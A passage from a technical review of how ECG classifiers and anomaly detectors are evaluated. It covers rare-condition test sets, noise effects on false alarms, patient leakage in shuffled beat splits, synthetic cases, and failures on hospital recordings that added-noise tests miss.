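| | | Frozen detector | 0.914 | 0.877 | 0.912 |
| | | Trained together | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.925 |

Pretraining helped the rare group most. With the detector frozen, nearly all of the gain was in specificity, and sensitivity rose by only 0.001.

Even a specificity of 0.925 is low for a rare condition. The test year contained 15 ECGs with second-degree type 2 atrioventricular block, a fault in which some beats fail to reach the ventricles. If that specificity held for the whole year, the classifier would wrongly report the block in about 14,200 other ECGs. During a trial in the hospital's emergency department, the researchers avoided this problem by showing cardiologists the five most likely types instead of every alarm.

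That trial used 238 ECGs. For the less common types, the classifier's sensitivity was 0.59, compared with 0.47 for cardiologists working without a time limit and 0.71 for cardiologists who saw its suggestions. The published rates are consistent with the classifier finding 29 of 49 cases, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.45 to 0.72 for its sensitivity. The trial included none of the 43 rare types.

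A sensitivity of 0.59 is far below the 0.94 for uncommon types in the main test. Specificity was higher, at 0.99, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the drop in sensitivity. Emergency patients also move more and may have noisier ECGs, but the researchers didn't measure this.

The second hospital, Renji, supplied 1,385 ECGs that Huang and colleagues describe as atypical cases. The pretrained model's AUROC there was 0.85, compared with 0.77 without pretraining. However, most of these ECGs showed familiar conditions such as atrial fibrillation, heart attacks and bundle branch blocks. Only one had a label from the list of 43 rare types.

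### Disease and disturbance in one score

Suppose a network restores the normal part of a heartbeat well, but restores neither the effect of a disease nor any added noise. If these are independent, the average squared error is roughly

E = R + D + N

where R is the ordinary restoration error, D the power of the abnormality and N the power of the noise. Someone who knows only E can't tell whether D or N made it large.

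*Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (Han, Heo and colleagues, 2025) uses restoration error to measure noise instead of disease. The team trained a network on clean ECGs to remove artificial noise step by step, then treated a poor restoration as a sign of a noisy recording. Noisy ECGs had the largest restoration errors, but clean ECGs from people with heart abnormalities had larger errors than clean normal ones. The measure therefore partly reflected disease, even though the training set was large enough that it must have included many abnormal ECGs.

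Noise can also be much easier to detect than disease. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of small detector in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*. For each disease test, they removed one diagnosis from the PTB-XL training data, then measured how well the detector picked it out. For the noise test, they used wearable recordings in which experts could not find the QRS complexes. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. Deep SVDD learns to place familiar ECGs close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as its score.

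| Detector | Thickened heart muscle | Conduction fault | ST or T wave change | Heart attack | Unreadable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The comparison is a little unfair because the noise was extreme, while the disease tests required separating one diagnosis from a mixture of normal ECGs and other diagnoses. Still, a program that scores 0.99 for noise and 0.59 for heart attacks will mostly flag bad recordings if the data contain both.

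Ibrahim and colleagues want their detector to reject both noisy ECGs and ECGs of unfamiliar diseases before they reach a classifier. In a simulation with electrode motion noise in about 16.5% of the ECGs, this raised accuracy by up to 21 percentage points, with every rejection of either kind counted as correct. That scoring makes sense if a doctor reviews every rejected ECG. But if a rejection only leads to another recording, a patient with an unfamiliar disease may have to repeat it many times.

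*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) explains that movement or a detached electrode can look just like ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, on a single ECG lead. Telling them apart requires other information, and the study uses blood pressure because electrical interference doesn't change it. During training, the network had to predict blood pressure from the ECG, which discouraged it from relying on artifacts. Only 36% of the recordings included blood pressure.

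### A small rise in every score

A developer who has no labelled recordings of disease can set the alarm threshold from normal recordings alone, for instance at the 95th percentile of their anomaly scores. By design, 5% of clean normal ECGs then cause a false alarm.

Suppose clean normal ECGs have an average score of 1.0 and abnormal ones 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a bell-shaped distribution. The threshold is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.2 = 1.33. Now add noise that raises every score by 0.3, and test 1,000 normal and 50 abnormal ECGs:

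| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECGs flagged (of 1,000) | 50 | 442 |
| Abnormal ECGs flagged (of 50) | 40 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 44% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |

This is another case of alarm flooding, which AUROC doesn't show. As with the heart-failure model, a threshold raised to suit noisy ECGs would be too high for clean ones, where sensitivity would fall from 0.80 to 0.26.

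Even faint noise can raise the scores of normal ECGs. If the detector restores clean ECGs with an error of 1% of the signal's power, noise with 0.3% of that power raises the average normal score from 1.0 to 1.3. This is a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, a level of noise that *DeepArrhythmia* would call barely perceptible. A detector that restores clean ECGs more accurately would be affected by even fainter noise.

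Dividing by σ, as the ECG-LT detector does, may make this worse. The flat stretches between beats are easy to restore, so σ should be small there, and a little muscle noise would add a lot to the anomaly score. The network might raise σ for a noisy ECG, but training on normal hospital recordings does little to encourage this.

In *ArrythML*, Nagarajan and Polachan (2026) set a lower threshold for a heartbeat detector small enough to run on a wearable device. The threshold was the average error on normal beats plus one standard deviation. If the errors followed a bell curve, 16% of normal beats would exceed it even without added noise. The researchers traced some of the detector's mistakes to noise and left out the problem records and segments before calculating the final sensitivity of 84%, so that figure is a poor guide to how the detector would perform on a moving wearer.

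### What the ECG-LT studies did about noise

Neither ECG-LT paper reports tests with added noise. Both studies filter the recordings to remove high-frequency noise and reduce baseline wander, and measure performance only on the filtered hospital ECGs. The results therefore don't show how much the detector's false alarms would rise on a noisy ward. The effect on the classifier is also unknown and would have to be measured separately, because the classifier uses features extracted by the networks rather than the restoration error.

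The studies do include some naturally noisy recordings, but they treat noise as a diagnosis. Four of the 43 rare "anomalies" are recording faults:

| Label | ECGs in all | ECGs in the test year |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle artifact | 61 | 15 |
| Lead detachment | 51 | 0 |
| Unstable baseline | 47 | 5 |
| Baseline drift | 4 | 1 |

Giving artifacts their own labels makes sense for the classifier, which can then learn to report muscle noise instead of a disease. For the detector, however, it means that an alarm on a healthy person's ECG counts as correct if the recording has a muscle artifact label, but as false if the same noise was added to a normal ECG in a noise test.

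At most 163 of more than a million ECGs have one of these labels. In PTB-XL, about 11% of individual leads are marked as noisy. The Shanghai cardiologists probably noted artifacts only when they were severe, so many mildly noisy ECGs must be in the normal group. Training on those ECGs may have made the detector tolerant of mild noise of the kind found in that hospital.

### Conditions with one test case

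The 386 ECGs in the rare test group are spread over many types. Six of the 43 types have no test cases, including ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal within minutes if untreated. Another 20 have one to nine cases. All six ECGs with a shortened QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) come from the test year, so the classifier had no training examples of this type.

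The Wilson formula shows how little such numbers can establish:

| Condition | Test cases | 95% interval for sensitivity if all are found | If one is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating bundle branch block | 1 | 0.21–1.00 | 0.00–0.79 |
| Heart attack limited to the inner wall | 3 | 0.44–1.00 | 0.21–0.94 |
| Old heart attack in the side wall | 7 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.49–0.97 |
| Second-degree type 2 atrioventricular block | 15 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.70–0.99 |
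| Second-degree sinoatrial block | 50 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |

The intervals should be wider still if one patient supplied several of the ECGs.

A single sensitivity for the whole group hides failures on the rarest types. A classifier could miss every case of the 11 types with one to four examples and still have a pooled sensitivity of 95%, because those types account for only 22 of the 442 rare labels in the test ECGs.

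Jiang and colleagues instead calculate sensitivity for each type and then average over the 37 types. This gives the smallest classes more influence, but one ECG of alternating bundle branch block then counts as much as 50 of sinoatrial block. Whether the classifier finds that one ECG changes the average by 0.027. If the classifier found every case of 34 types and none of the other three, the average would be 0.919, almost the same as the reported 0.922.

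Huang and colleagues report a margin of ±0.086 for this average. The textbook formula for a proportion gives exactly that margin for 37 observations, so the calculation seems to have treated each type as one patient. Resampling patients, as Mohammadi and Zarei did for seizures, would give a better margin, but it can't help with types that have only one test case. Results for those types are better reported as counts, such as "found 1 of 1".

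### Copies and synthetic patients

Copying the ECGs of a rare class makes test results look more precise than they are. Suppose a classifier finds two of three test cases, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.21 to 0.94. If the tester includes each case ten times, the classifier finds 20 of 30 and the interval shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.81, although the evidence still comes from three patients. Adding different noise to each copy shows how noise affects results for those three patients, but not how the classifier would perform on others.

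Programs can also synthesise rare cases. A common method takes a real case a, finds a similar one b, and creates a new case between them:

new case = a + λ(b − a), with λ a random number from 0 to 1

The new case contains only information from a and b. Adding it to the training set can help by giving a rare class more weight. In a test set, it doesn't add another patient, and the mixture may not resemble any signal a heart would produce.

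It matters even more whether a developer splits the data before or after creating synthetic cases. If the split comes after, a real case may land in the test set while a near-copy of it lands in the training set. If 20% of the cases go to the test set at random, both parents of a synthetic test case will be in the test set only about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so about 96% of synthetic test cases will have at least one parent in the training set. The classifier can then score well by memorizing training cases.

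Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found this mistake in research on premature birth. They examined 24 machine-learning studies that used the same 300 electrical recordings of the uterus, only 38 of which came from women who gave birth early. Eleven of the studies appeared to have created synthetic cases before the split. Many of the 24 reported near-perfect results, although the best single measurement from the recordings had an AUROC of only 0.69.

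The recordings may still be useful despite the leak. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* makes the same criticism of earlier work, but reports an AUROC of 0.945 from a method that added no synthetic cases to the final training data. That result needs to be confirmed in new patients because the data include so few early births.

### Invented anomalies

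When real anomalies are scarce, testers can add artificial ones to recordings. *SensorWF* (2026) describes a test with six kinds of artificial fault inserted into 20 ECGs from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. An autoencoder detected the faults with an AUROC of 0.915, while a simple statistical rule did no better than chance (0.487). This is a reasonable test for a program that looks for faulty sensors. But a good score doesn't show that the program can detect disease, and in a disease detector the same sensitivity to faults would cause false alarms.

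Medical imaging offers some evidence on whether invented anomalies predict anything broader. Zimmerer, Full and colleagues (2022), in *MOOD 2020*, report a competition in which eight detectors learned from normal brain and abdominal scans, then faced a hidden set of anomalies. The organisers also made a much simpler test by placing spheres and cubes of random brightness in scans. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation:

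| | Scoring whole scans | Locating the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Abdomen | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The same detector ranked first in both tests in every case. With eight entries, though, a random order would give a tau of 0.36 or more about one time in seven, so the brain result for whole scans is weak evidence. Most anomalies in the main test were also artificial, so agreement between the two tests doesn't establish that either predicts performance on real disease. Zimmerer and colleagues recommend the simple test as a development aid, but don't believe a detector tuned on it will automatically work elsewhere.

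The competition results followed the same pattern as the ECG results. Detectors were best at finding obvious damage to the whole scan, such as missing slices. For most other kinds of anomaly, including the medical ones, a doctor would have had to check more than half of the normal scans to catch 95% of the anomalies.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Researchers often test anomaly detectors by removing one class from the training data and treating it as the anomaly, as Ibrahim's team did with heart attacks. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) did this for every class in three collections of everyday images, using three standard detectors. When the detectors used the raw pixels, AUROC fell below 0.5 for only 3% of the combinations of class and detector in the clothing collection, whose classes were the most distinct, but for 43% in the other two. An AUROC below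 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate the "anomalies" as more normal than the normal images.

When the removed class lies in the middle of the others, a detector that measures distance from the typical image gives it low anomaly scores and gives high scores to unusual members of the normal classes. Reversing the score would improve detection of that class but worsen detection of other anomalies, and in practice nobody knows in advance which kind will appear.

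Ascárate and colleagues suggest checking, before running such a test, what share of each image's nearest neighbours belong to a different class. This share was about 24% for the clothing images and 76% to 84% for the others. They didn't test medical data, but the diffusion model's AUROC of 0.52 for heart attacks suggests that ECG classes can overlap in the same way.

An ECG with a long pause might also have a lower restoration error than a normal one, because the trace goes flat when the heart pauses and a flat line is easy to restore. The ECG-LT papers give the detector's results only for whole groups of conditions, which could hide this problem in the 12 test ECGs with sinus arrest (a pause in the heart's natural pacemaker). Added noise would raise the restoration error of these ECGs and might push it over the threshold. Sensitivity would then appear to improve even though the detector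 had not recognised the pause.

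## Failures on hospital recordings that added noise would not reveal

Adding noise to a recording does not change the patient's underlying heartbeat, so a classifier can pass a noise test and still fail on patients whose hearts differ from those in its training data, much as the seizure detectors struggled at the Danish hospital. In *Beyond MIT-BIH* (2026), Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues at the Medical University of Innsbruck describe two such failures, which they found by running a heartbeat classifier on 706,073 hospital ECGs.

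### A good score on familiar recordings

The team started from their own foundation model, xECG, which had already learned general features from about eight million ECGs (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025, *BenchECG and xECG*). They then trained it to label single beats, using two small collections, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database and INCART, from St Petersburg. They used different MIT-BIH patients for training and testing.

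On the MIT-BIH test patients, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.973 for ventricular beats but a macro F1 of only 0.599. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes, so their scores add up to about 3. If the classifier was nearly perfect on normal beats, normal and ventricular beats account for almost 2 of that total, and the other three classes averaged about 0.35. Those three classes are small. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard test half of the database has 3,221 ventricular beats but only 388 fusion beats and seven unclassifiable ones. The unclassifiable class counts for a fifth of the macro F1, although seven beats, like the few cases of the rare heart conditions, are too few to show much about the classifier.

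A hospital that only wanted to find ventricular beats might ignore the low average and rely on the 0.973. The team tested that use on two collections of short twelve-lead ECGs, CPSC 2018 from Chinese hospitals and MIMIC-IV-ECG from an American hospital. Here the classifier had to decide whether each recording contained any ventricular beats.

| Collection | What counts as a case | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
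|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | One beat | at least 0.947 | at least 0.947 | 0.973 |
| CPSC 2018 (6,871 ECGs) | One recording | 0.930 | 0.501 | 0.65 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (706,073 ECGs) | One recording | 0.826 | 0.648 | 0.726 |

(The lower limits in the first row are calculated from the F1 score by assuming that the other measure is 1.) On CPSC 2018, the classifier still found most of the recordings with ventricular beats, but it raised one false alarm for every correct alarm.

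Part of that drop comes from counting recordings instead of beats. An F1 of 0.973 on the MIT-BIH test half means the classifier mislabeled at most about 180 beats as ventricular, or 0.4% of the non-ventricular beats. A ten-second ECG has about 12 beats. If one false label is enough to flag a recording, and false labels occur at random, the same error rate would flag 4.5% of the ECGs without ventricular beats.

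In a set of 1,000 ECGs, 100 of them with ventricular beats, the classifier would raise 93 correct alarms at a sensitivity of 0.93 and about 41 false ones, for a PPV of 0.70. A PPV of 0.50 would require 93 false alarms. On these assumptions, the change of unit accounts for up to 41 of those 93, and the rest come from the new patients and equipment.

### Other diseases mistaken for ventricular beats

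On CPSC 2018, most false alarms came from recordings with right bundle branch block, atrial fibrillation or premature atrial contractions (early beats from the upper chambers). On MIMIC-IV-ECG, 52.5% of the falsely flagged recordings contained a conduction fault and 25.8% contained atrial fibrillation.

These conditions resemble ventricular beats in ways that probably explain the errors. A ventricular beat spreads slowly through the heart muscle, which makes its QRS complex wide. A bundle branch block also widens the QRS complex, because the signal reaches one ventricle late. Premature atrial contractions and some beats in atrial fibrillation arrive early, as premature ventricular beats do.

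The AAMI scheme puts beats with a bundle branch block in the normal class, so the classifier has to learn that some wide beats count as normal. It had few patients to learn this from. The eight million earlier ECGs presumably included many people with a bundle branch block, but the model had no beat labels for them.

The percentages alone don't show how much a conduction fault raises the risk of a false alarm, because that also depends on how common such faults are. If 15% of the hospital's ECGs without ventricular beats had a conduction fault, those ECGs would be about six times as likely as the others to cause a false alarm, but if 40% had one, they would be less than twice as likely.

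New recordings can also make a classifier miss abnormalities instead of raising false alarms. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) describes a program that tended to classify premature beats as normal on PTB-XL, a collection it had not been trained on. Its developers attribute the errors to unfamiliar artifacts from the recording equipment. A hospital therefore can't know in advance whether a new program will produce more false alarms or more missed cases.

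### Beats that straddle two windows

The second failure was in counting beats. xECG cuts each ECG into short windows that don't overlap, and the classifier labels each window. If a beat straddles the boundary between two windows, the classifier may detect it in both, and the program then counts it twice. To prevent this, the team first used a simple rule that treats consecutive windows with the same label as one beat.

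The rule works as long as an empty window separates one beat from the next. When the heart beats fast, neighbouring windows each contain a different beat, and the rule merges them. Suppose, for illustration, that each window lasts 0.4 seconds, every beat fits inside one window, and the classifier labels all of them correctly as normal:

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | True beats in 10 seconds | Windows from one beat to the next | Beats counted |
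|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 90 | 15 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 120 | 20 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 150 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

At 150 beats a minute every window contains a beat, so the windows form one unbroken run and the program counts a single beat. Above a certain rate, a faster heart gives a lower count. This matches the results on MIMIC-IV-ECG, where the correlation between counted and actual beats was 0.678 overall but −0.420 in patients whose hearts beat more than 120 times a minute. The error could be dangerous because the program would report several ventricular beats in quick succession, which may be ventricular tachycardia, as one ventricular beat.

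The team fixed the fault by training the network to mark the tall peak of each QRS complex as well as label beats, so the program could count peaks instead of runs of labels. The correlation rose to 0.961 overall and to 0.776 at fast heart rates. Some of the remaining gap between those two figures may be statistical, because correlations tend to be lower when the heart rates cover a narrower range. A high correlation also doesn't prove that the counts are right, since a program that found exactly half the beats in every recording would have a correlation of 1.

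On MIT-BIH, the joint model found peaks with an F1 of 0.996, where a peak counted as correct if it fell within 150 milliseconds of the true one. That tolerance makes the test easy. Lunelli and colleagues had already found that several models score above 0.99 with it, and proposed a window of 20 milliseconds instead.

*DeepArrhythmia* also recommends linking the detector and the classifier more closely, because its classifier did not reliably reject false beats that a separate detector passed on. However, joint training did not reduce the Innsbruck classifier's false alarms from other diseases. Finding a beat's peak precisely doesn't help determine whether a wide beat started in the ventricles.

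### Why a noise test misses both faults

Adding noise to the MIT-BIH recordings produces more recordings of the same patients, without introducing new cases of bundle branch block or faster heart rates.

Comparing a program's results on a clean recording and its noisy copy also misses errors that the program makes on both. If it detects only five of 20 beats in each, its measured loss is zero. PhysioNet's advice to start from records that the program already analyses almost perfectly makes this problem worse, because it excludes the patients on whom the program was already failing.

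Testers could reveal the counting fault without adding noise, by including patients with fast heart rates and comparing the program's count with the true one. The false alarms are harder to provoke artificially, because testers need recordings from many people who have the other diseases but no ventricular beats.

### The same patient in training and testing

The Innsbruck team at least kept its MIT-BIH training and test patients apart, but many developers cut all the recordings into single beats, shuffle them and set some aside for testing. A recording in the database has about 2,300 beats. If 80% of the beats go into training, the training set contains about 1,800 beats from the same recording as a typical test beat.

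Beats from one person tend to look alike. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.6% for identifying people by their ECGs when comparing two recordings from different sessions. Beats from a single half-hour recording should be even easier to match.

Suppose beats from one patient with a bundle branch block appear in both the training and test sets. The network trains on 1,800 of this patient's wide beats, all labelled normal, and so it labels the remaining ones correctly. It may have learned only that this particular shape is normal. The test doesn't measure whether the network can distinguish a bundle branch block from a ventricular beat in a new patient, which the Innsbruck classifier failed to do.

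Silva and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of ECG classification, mostly chosen because other researchers cite them often. Only 37 kept patients apart. One of these tested a convolutional network both ways:

| Patients | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared between training and test | 99.48% | 96.97% | 99.87% | 98.83% |
| Kept apart | 88.34% | 90.90% | 88.51% | 48.25% |

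Sensitivity fell by only six percentage points, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.13% to 11.49%, nearly ninety times as high. More than half the alarms were then false. (The published figures seem to be averages over several classes, so they don't convert into numbers of beats.)

Espinoza, Vergara Quezada and Caulier-Cisterna report an even larger drop in preliminary results from 2026 (*Explicit physiological knowledge enhances inter-patient robustness in single-lead beatwise ECG classification*). Their classifier labelled 99.93% of beats correctly under favourable conditions and 75.36% under a stricter test on new patients. Labelling every beat normal would be correct for about 89% of beats in the standard MIT-BIH test half, but the comparison is only rough because Espinoza and colleagues combined several databases with different mixtures of beats.

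Developers still publish results from shuffled beats, partly to compare their programs with earlier ones. *HAT‐ECG* reports 99.91% accuracy on shuffled beats, acknowledges that the figure may be too optimistic, and adds a separate test on new patients. It also argues that having the same patients in the training and test sets is realistic for a device tuned to its wearer. That is fair, but a real device could learn only from beats recorded before the ones it classifies, whereas shuffling also puts later beats in the training set.

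Silva and colleagues point out that even the standard split puts two records from the same patient, 201 and 202, in different halves, one in training and the other in test. This affects only one of the 22 test records, so it could raise a score slightly but could not account for a result like 0.973.

### Differences between patients and between databases

When a program does worse on a new collection, the cause may be the individual patients or something that all the recordings share, such as the equipment. *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (2026) offers a way to tell which. Its method adapts a heartbeat classifier to each new patient, using beats from that patient's recording. The researchers then replaced each patient's adjustment with a common one, calculated from the other patients in the same collection. Any improvement that remained must have come from differences shared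 by the whole collection.

On Icentia11k, a collection of recordings from wearable patches, the personal adjustment raised performance by 14.1 percentage points and the common one by only 0.5. The split varied widely across the collections:

| Test collection | Gain from the common adjustment | Further gain from the patient's own |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH test half, 21 training patients | 0.6% | 99.4% |
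| Icentia11k | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| MIT-BIH test half, 14 training patients | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| MIT-BIH Supraventricular Arrhythmia Database | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| INCART | 72.3% | 27.7% |

In four of the five tests, differences between patients mattered more. But the two MIT-BIH rows use the same test half and have different results, so the shares depend on the training patients as well as the test collection. The shares also cover only the losses this method can repair. A disease missing from the training data would cause a loss that both adjustments might fail to recover.

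Training and testing on different patients from one hospital can't reveal a problem that affects all the recordings from another. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) warns that ordinary cross-validation can give misleading results on medical data, and shows how using recordings from several sources reduces the problem. A developer who has recordings from several sources can hold out each source in turn, train on the others, and test on the one held out.

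### Atrial fibrillation in intensive care

One study of natural noise allows a rough comparison of the effects of new recordings and of noise. In *A deep learning model for the classification of atrial fibrillation*, Chen, Maslove and colleagues (2023) trained a network on standard ECGs from a hospital in Shaoxing, China. They tested it on bedside monitor recordings from an intensive care unit in Kingston, Ontario, using one random ten-second segment per patient. Critical care physicians labelled the rhythms, and one of them also marked each segment as clean or noisy.

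| Test recordings | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaoxing | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.828 |
| Kingston, all | 0.935 | 0.837 | 0.886 | 0.548 |
| Kingston, clean | 0.948 | 0.835 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Kingston, noisy | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.646 | 0.451 |

Sensitivity was 0.115 lower on clean Kingston recordings than on Shaoxing recordings, while specificity hardly changed. Noise in the Kingston recordings lowered specificity by 0.289 but left sensitivity about the same. A test that added noise to the Shaoxing ECGs might have predicted the extra false alarms, but it would probably have missed the loss of sensitivity, which occurred even on clean recordings.

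The published rates and totals give the number of patients behind each figure:

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, detected | 66 | 37 |
| Atrial fibrillation, missed | 13 | 7 |
| Normal (sinus) rhythm, false alarm | 40 | 45 |
| Normal (sinus) rhythm, no alarm | 579 | 82 |

Noisy segments made up a fifth of the total but caused 45 of the 85 false alarms. The lower specificity is unlikely to be due to chance, because the Wilson intervals (0.91 to 0.95 for clean segments, 0.56 to 0.72 for noisy ones) are far apart. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker because the noisy group had only 44 cases of atrial fibrillation. The interval for sensitivity runs from 0.71 to 0.92, so noise could have lowered it meaningfully without the study detecting the drop.

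The PPVs understate the harm because atrial fibrillation was present in 26% of the noisy segments but only 11% of the clean ones. If it had also been present in 11% of the noisy segments, their PPV would have been about 0.23 instead of 0.45.

This link between noise and illness also makes the cause of the lost specificity less certain. Patients with noisy recordings may have been sicker or more restless, with faster or less regular rhythms that the network would have misclassified even without noise. Adding matching noise to the 698 clean segments would help settle this. If specificity fell to about 0.65, noise alone could account for the loss.

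Han and colleagues measured noise by restoration error, and their results are open to a similar doubt. Their atrial fibrillation classifier was less accurate on recordings that this method rated as poorer. But heart abnormalities also raised the restoration error, so the "poor" group may have contained more abnormalities that were hard to classify, as well as more noise.

In the test by Bender, Gemke and colleagues, natural noise mainly made a network miss atrial fibrillation rather than raise false alarms. The two studies used different networks and patients, which may explain the difference.

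Chen and colleagues also left out 115 of the 984 segments. The physicians could not determine the rhythm in 87 of them, usually because of noise, and the other 28 showed pacemaker beats or less common rhythms. A monitor in use would have to handle all of these, including the kinds of rhythm that the Innsbruck classifier got wrong. If the network raised alarms on the 87 unreadable segments as often as on noisy normal ones, it would add about 31 alarms to the 188 it raised in the test.

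A hospital could avoid more than half of the false alarms by ignoring every noisy segment, but in Kingston that would also have discarded 37 of the 103 correct detections. Automatic quality filters may discard even more, because they can misclassify signs of disease as noise. *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) tested a filter that accepted 98.2% of the signal from people with a normal rhythm but only 76.9% of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. Some of the rejected signal was no doubt noisy, but in another collection the filter accepted 91.2% of recordings with sinus arrhythmia, in which the beats keep their normal shape, and only 51.2% of those with one of 59 rarer abnormal rhythms.

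## What the cases share, where they differ and which faults distort the results

The eight cases used different noise, thresholds and measures:

| Case | Source of the noise | Alarm threshold | Main measures | How it failed | Checked on natural noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat detectors of the 1980s | Recorded from volunteers | Built into each program | Sensitivity and PPV for beats | Missed beats and false ones | No |
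| Networks trained on clean ECGs | The same volunteer recordings | None (picks one of three diagnoses) | F1 | Direction unknown | Only on mildly noisy ECGs |
| Ten diagnostic ECG models | Formulas, blanked leads | Fixed on clean ECGs | Macro F1 | Direction unknown | No |
| Heart-failure screening | Volunteer recordings, handheld recorder | Fixed on clean ECGs | AUROC, sensitivity, specificity | False alarms | No |
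| Smartwatch screening | Natural | Not reported | AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, NPV | No clear failure | Natural noise only |
| Seizure detectors | Formulas, blanked electrodes | Fixed in each detector | F1, sensitivity, false alarms per day | Misses or false alarms, depending on the corruption | No |
| Rare heart conditions | None added | Set for 90% sensitivity (detector) | AUROC, sensitivity, specificity | Noise not tested | No |
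| Heartbeat classifier on hospital ECGs | Natural, not measured | None (one label per beat) | Sensitivity, PPV, F1 | False alarms from other diseases, miscounted fast beats | Natural noise only |

None of the teams that added strong noise also tested the same classifier on natural noise of similar strength. Venton and colleagues came closest by running their networks on the original, mostly unfiltered ECGs, but these were much cleaner than the simulated ones. The two teams that used natural recordings added no noise for comparison.

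### Why noise sets off one program and silences another

Very strong noise leaves almost none of the heart or brain signal, so a classifier in effect scores the noise alone. If pure noise scores above the alarm threshold, the classifier flags almost everyone, and if it scores below, almost no one. The Yale heart-failure model apparently scores noise above the threshold, since handheld noise made it flag 877 people in 1,000. Two of the seizure detectors flagged almost no one under poor electrode contact, because rescaling and filtering left their networks with a nearly flat line.

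Developers could learn early which way noise skews a classifier's output by running it on noise that contains no heartbeat. *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* describes such a test of a quality filter, which accepted only 2.2% of the MIT-BIH noise recordings as clean ECG. The same test of a disease classifier would measure the share of pure noise that it labels as disease.

Whether a detector misses more seizures or raises more false alarms also depends on the disturbance. EventNet, the seizure detector that takes raw voltages, missed more seizures when Mohammadi and Zarei added slow contact noise. But on the Siena recordings, sudden spikes in 1% of the samples multiplied its false alarms by 14. EEGWaveNet, which doesn't rescale its input either, kept its sensitivity under contact noise, while the two detectors that rescale their input detected almost nothing.

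Noise generally raises an anomaly detector's restoration error, so it should produce false alarms. With ordinary classifiers, the type of error is harder to predict, even for the same disease. Natural noise mainly caused missed atrial fibrillation in the test by Bender and colleagues, but mainly false alarms in the Kingston intensive care unit.

### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

A noise test could predict which of several models will do best on real recordings, or how much performance a particular model will lose. The evidence for predicting the best model is stronger, though it comes from photographs.

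Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested programs that label every pixel of a street scene, for instance as road or car. They ran each program on pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, and on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. They then calculated the correlation between the programs' scores on the two sets:

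| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The overall correlation is fairly high, but the individual ones vary widely. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow did best of all, although the researchers note that it looks different from real snow to a human. How realistic a corruption looks therefore seems a poor guide to whether it is a good substitute, which is a reason for caution about choosing ECG noise by its appearance.

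The study correlates the programs' scores, not how far each score drops from clear pictures to degraded ones. A program that is better on clear pictures will tend to be better on all of them, so some of the 0.76 correlation may reflect general quality instead of robustness. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the drop. If three programs scored 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 on artificial corruption and 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 in real bad weather, the correlation would be 1, even though the simulation had underestimated each program's loss by 0.20.

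In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance a program that answers questions about medical images lost when the data changed. They divided its score on changed data by its score on familiar data, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.60, for example, gives a ratio of 0.75. Medium-strength blur, noise and brightness changes did less harm than two real changes, so the team concluded that artificial corruptions don't capture the difficulty of real changes.

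However, the two real changes were in the type of scan and the type of question, not in image quality. In one, the program had trained on CT and MRI scans and was then tested on X-rays. In the other, it was tested on questions about organ size, which its training had left out. The comparison also used only one model and one dataset. It shows that an image-noise test can miss problems unrelated to noise, as happened with the Innsbruck heartbeat classifier, but it doesn't show that artificial blur is milder than real blur.

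The two studies are therefore compatible. A simulation can rank models roughly correctly and still give a poor estimate of how much performance any of them will lose in use.

### A simulated test used as an explanation

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation from Dynamic ECG Recordings*, used a noise test to explain a weak result on real recordings. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation from three heartbeats at a time, then tried it on other collections:

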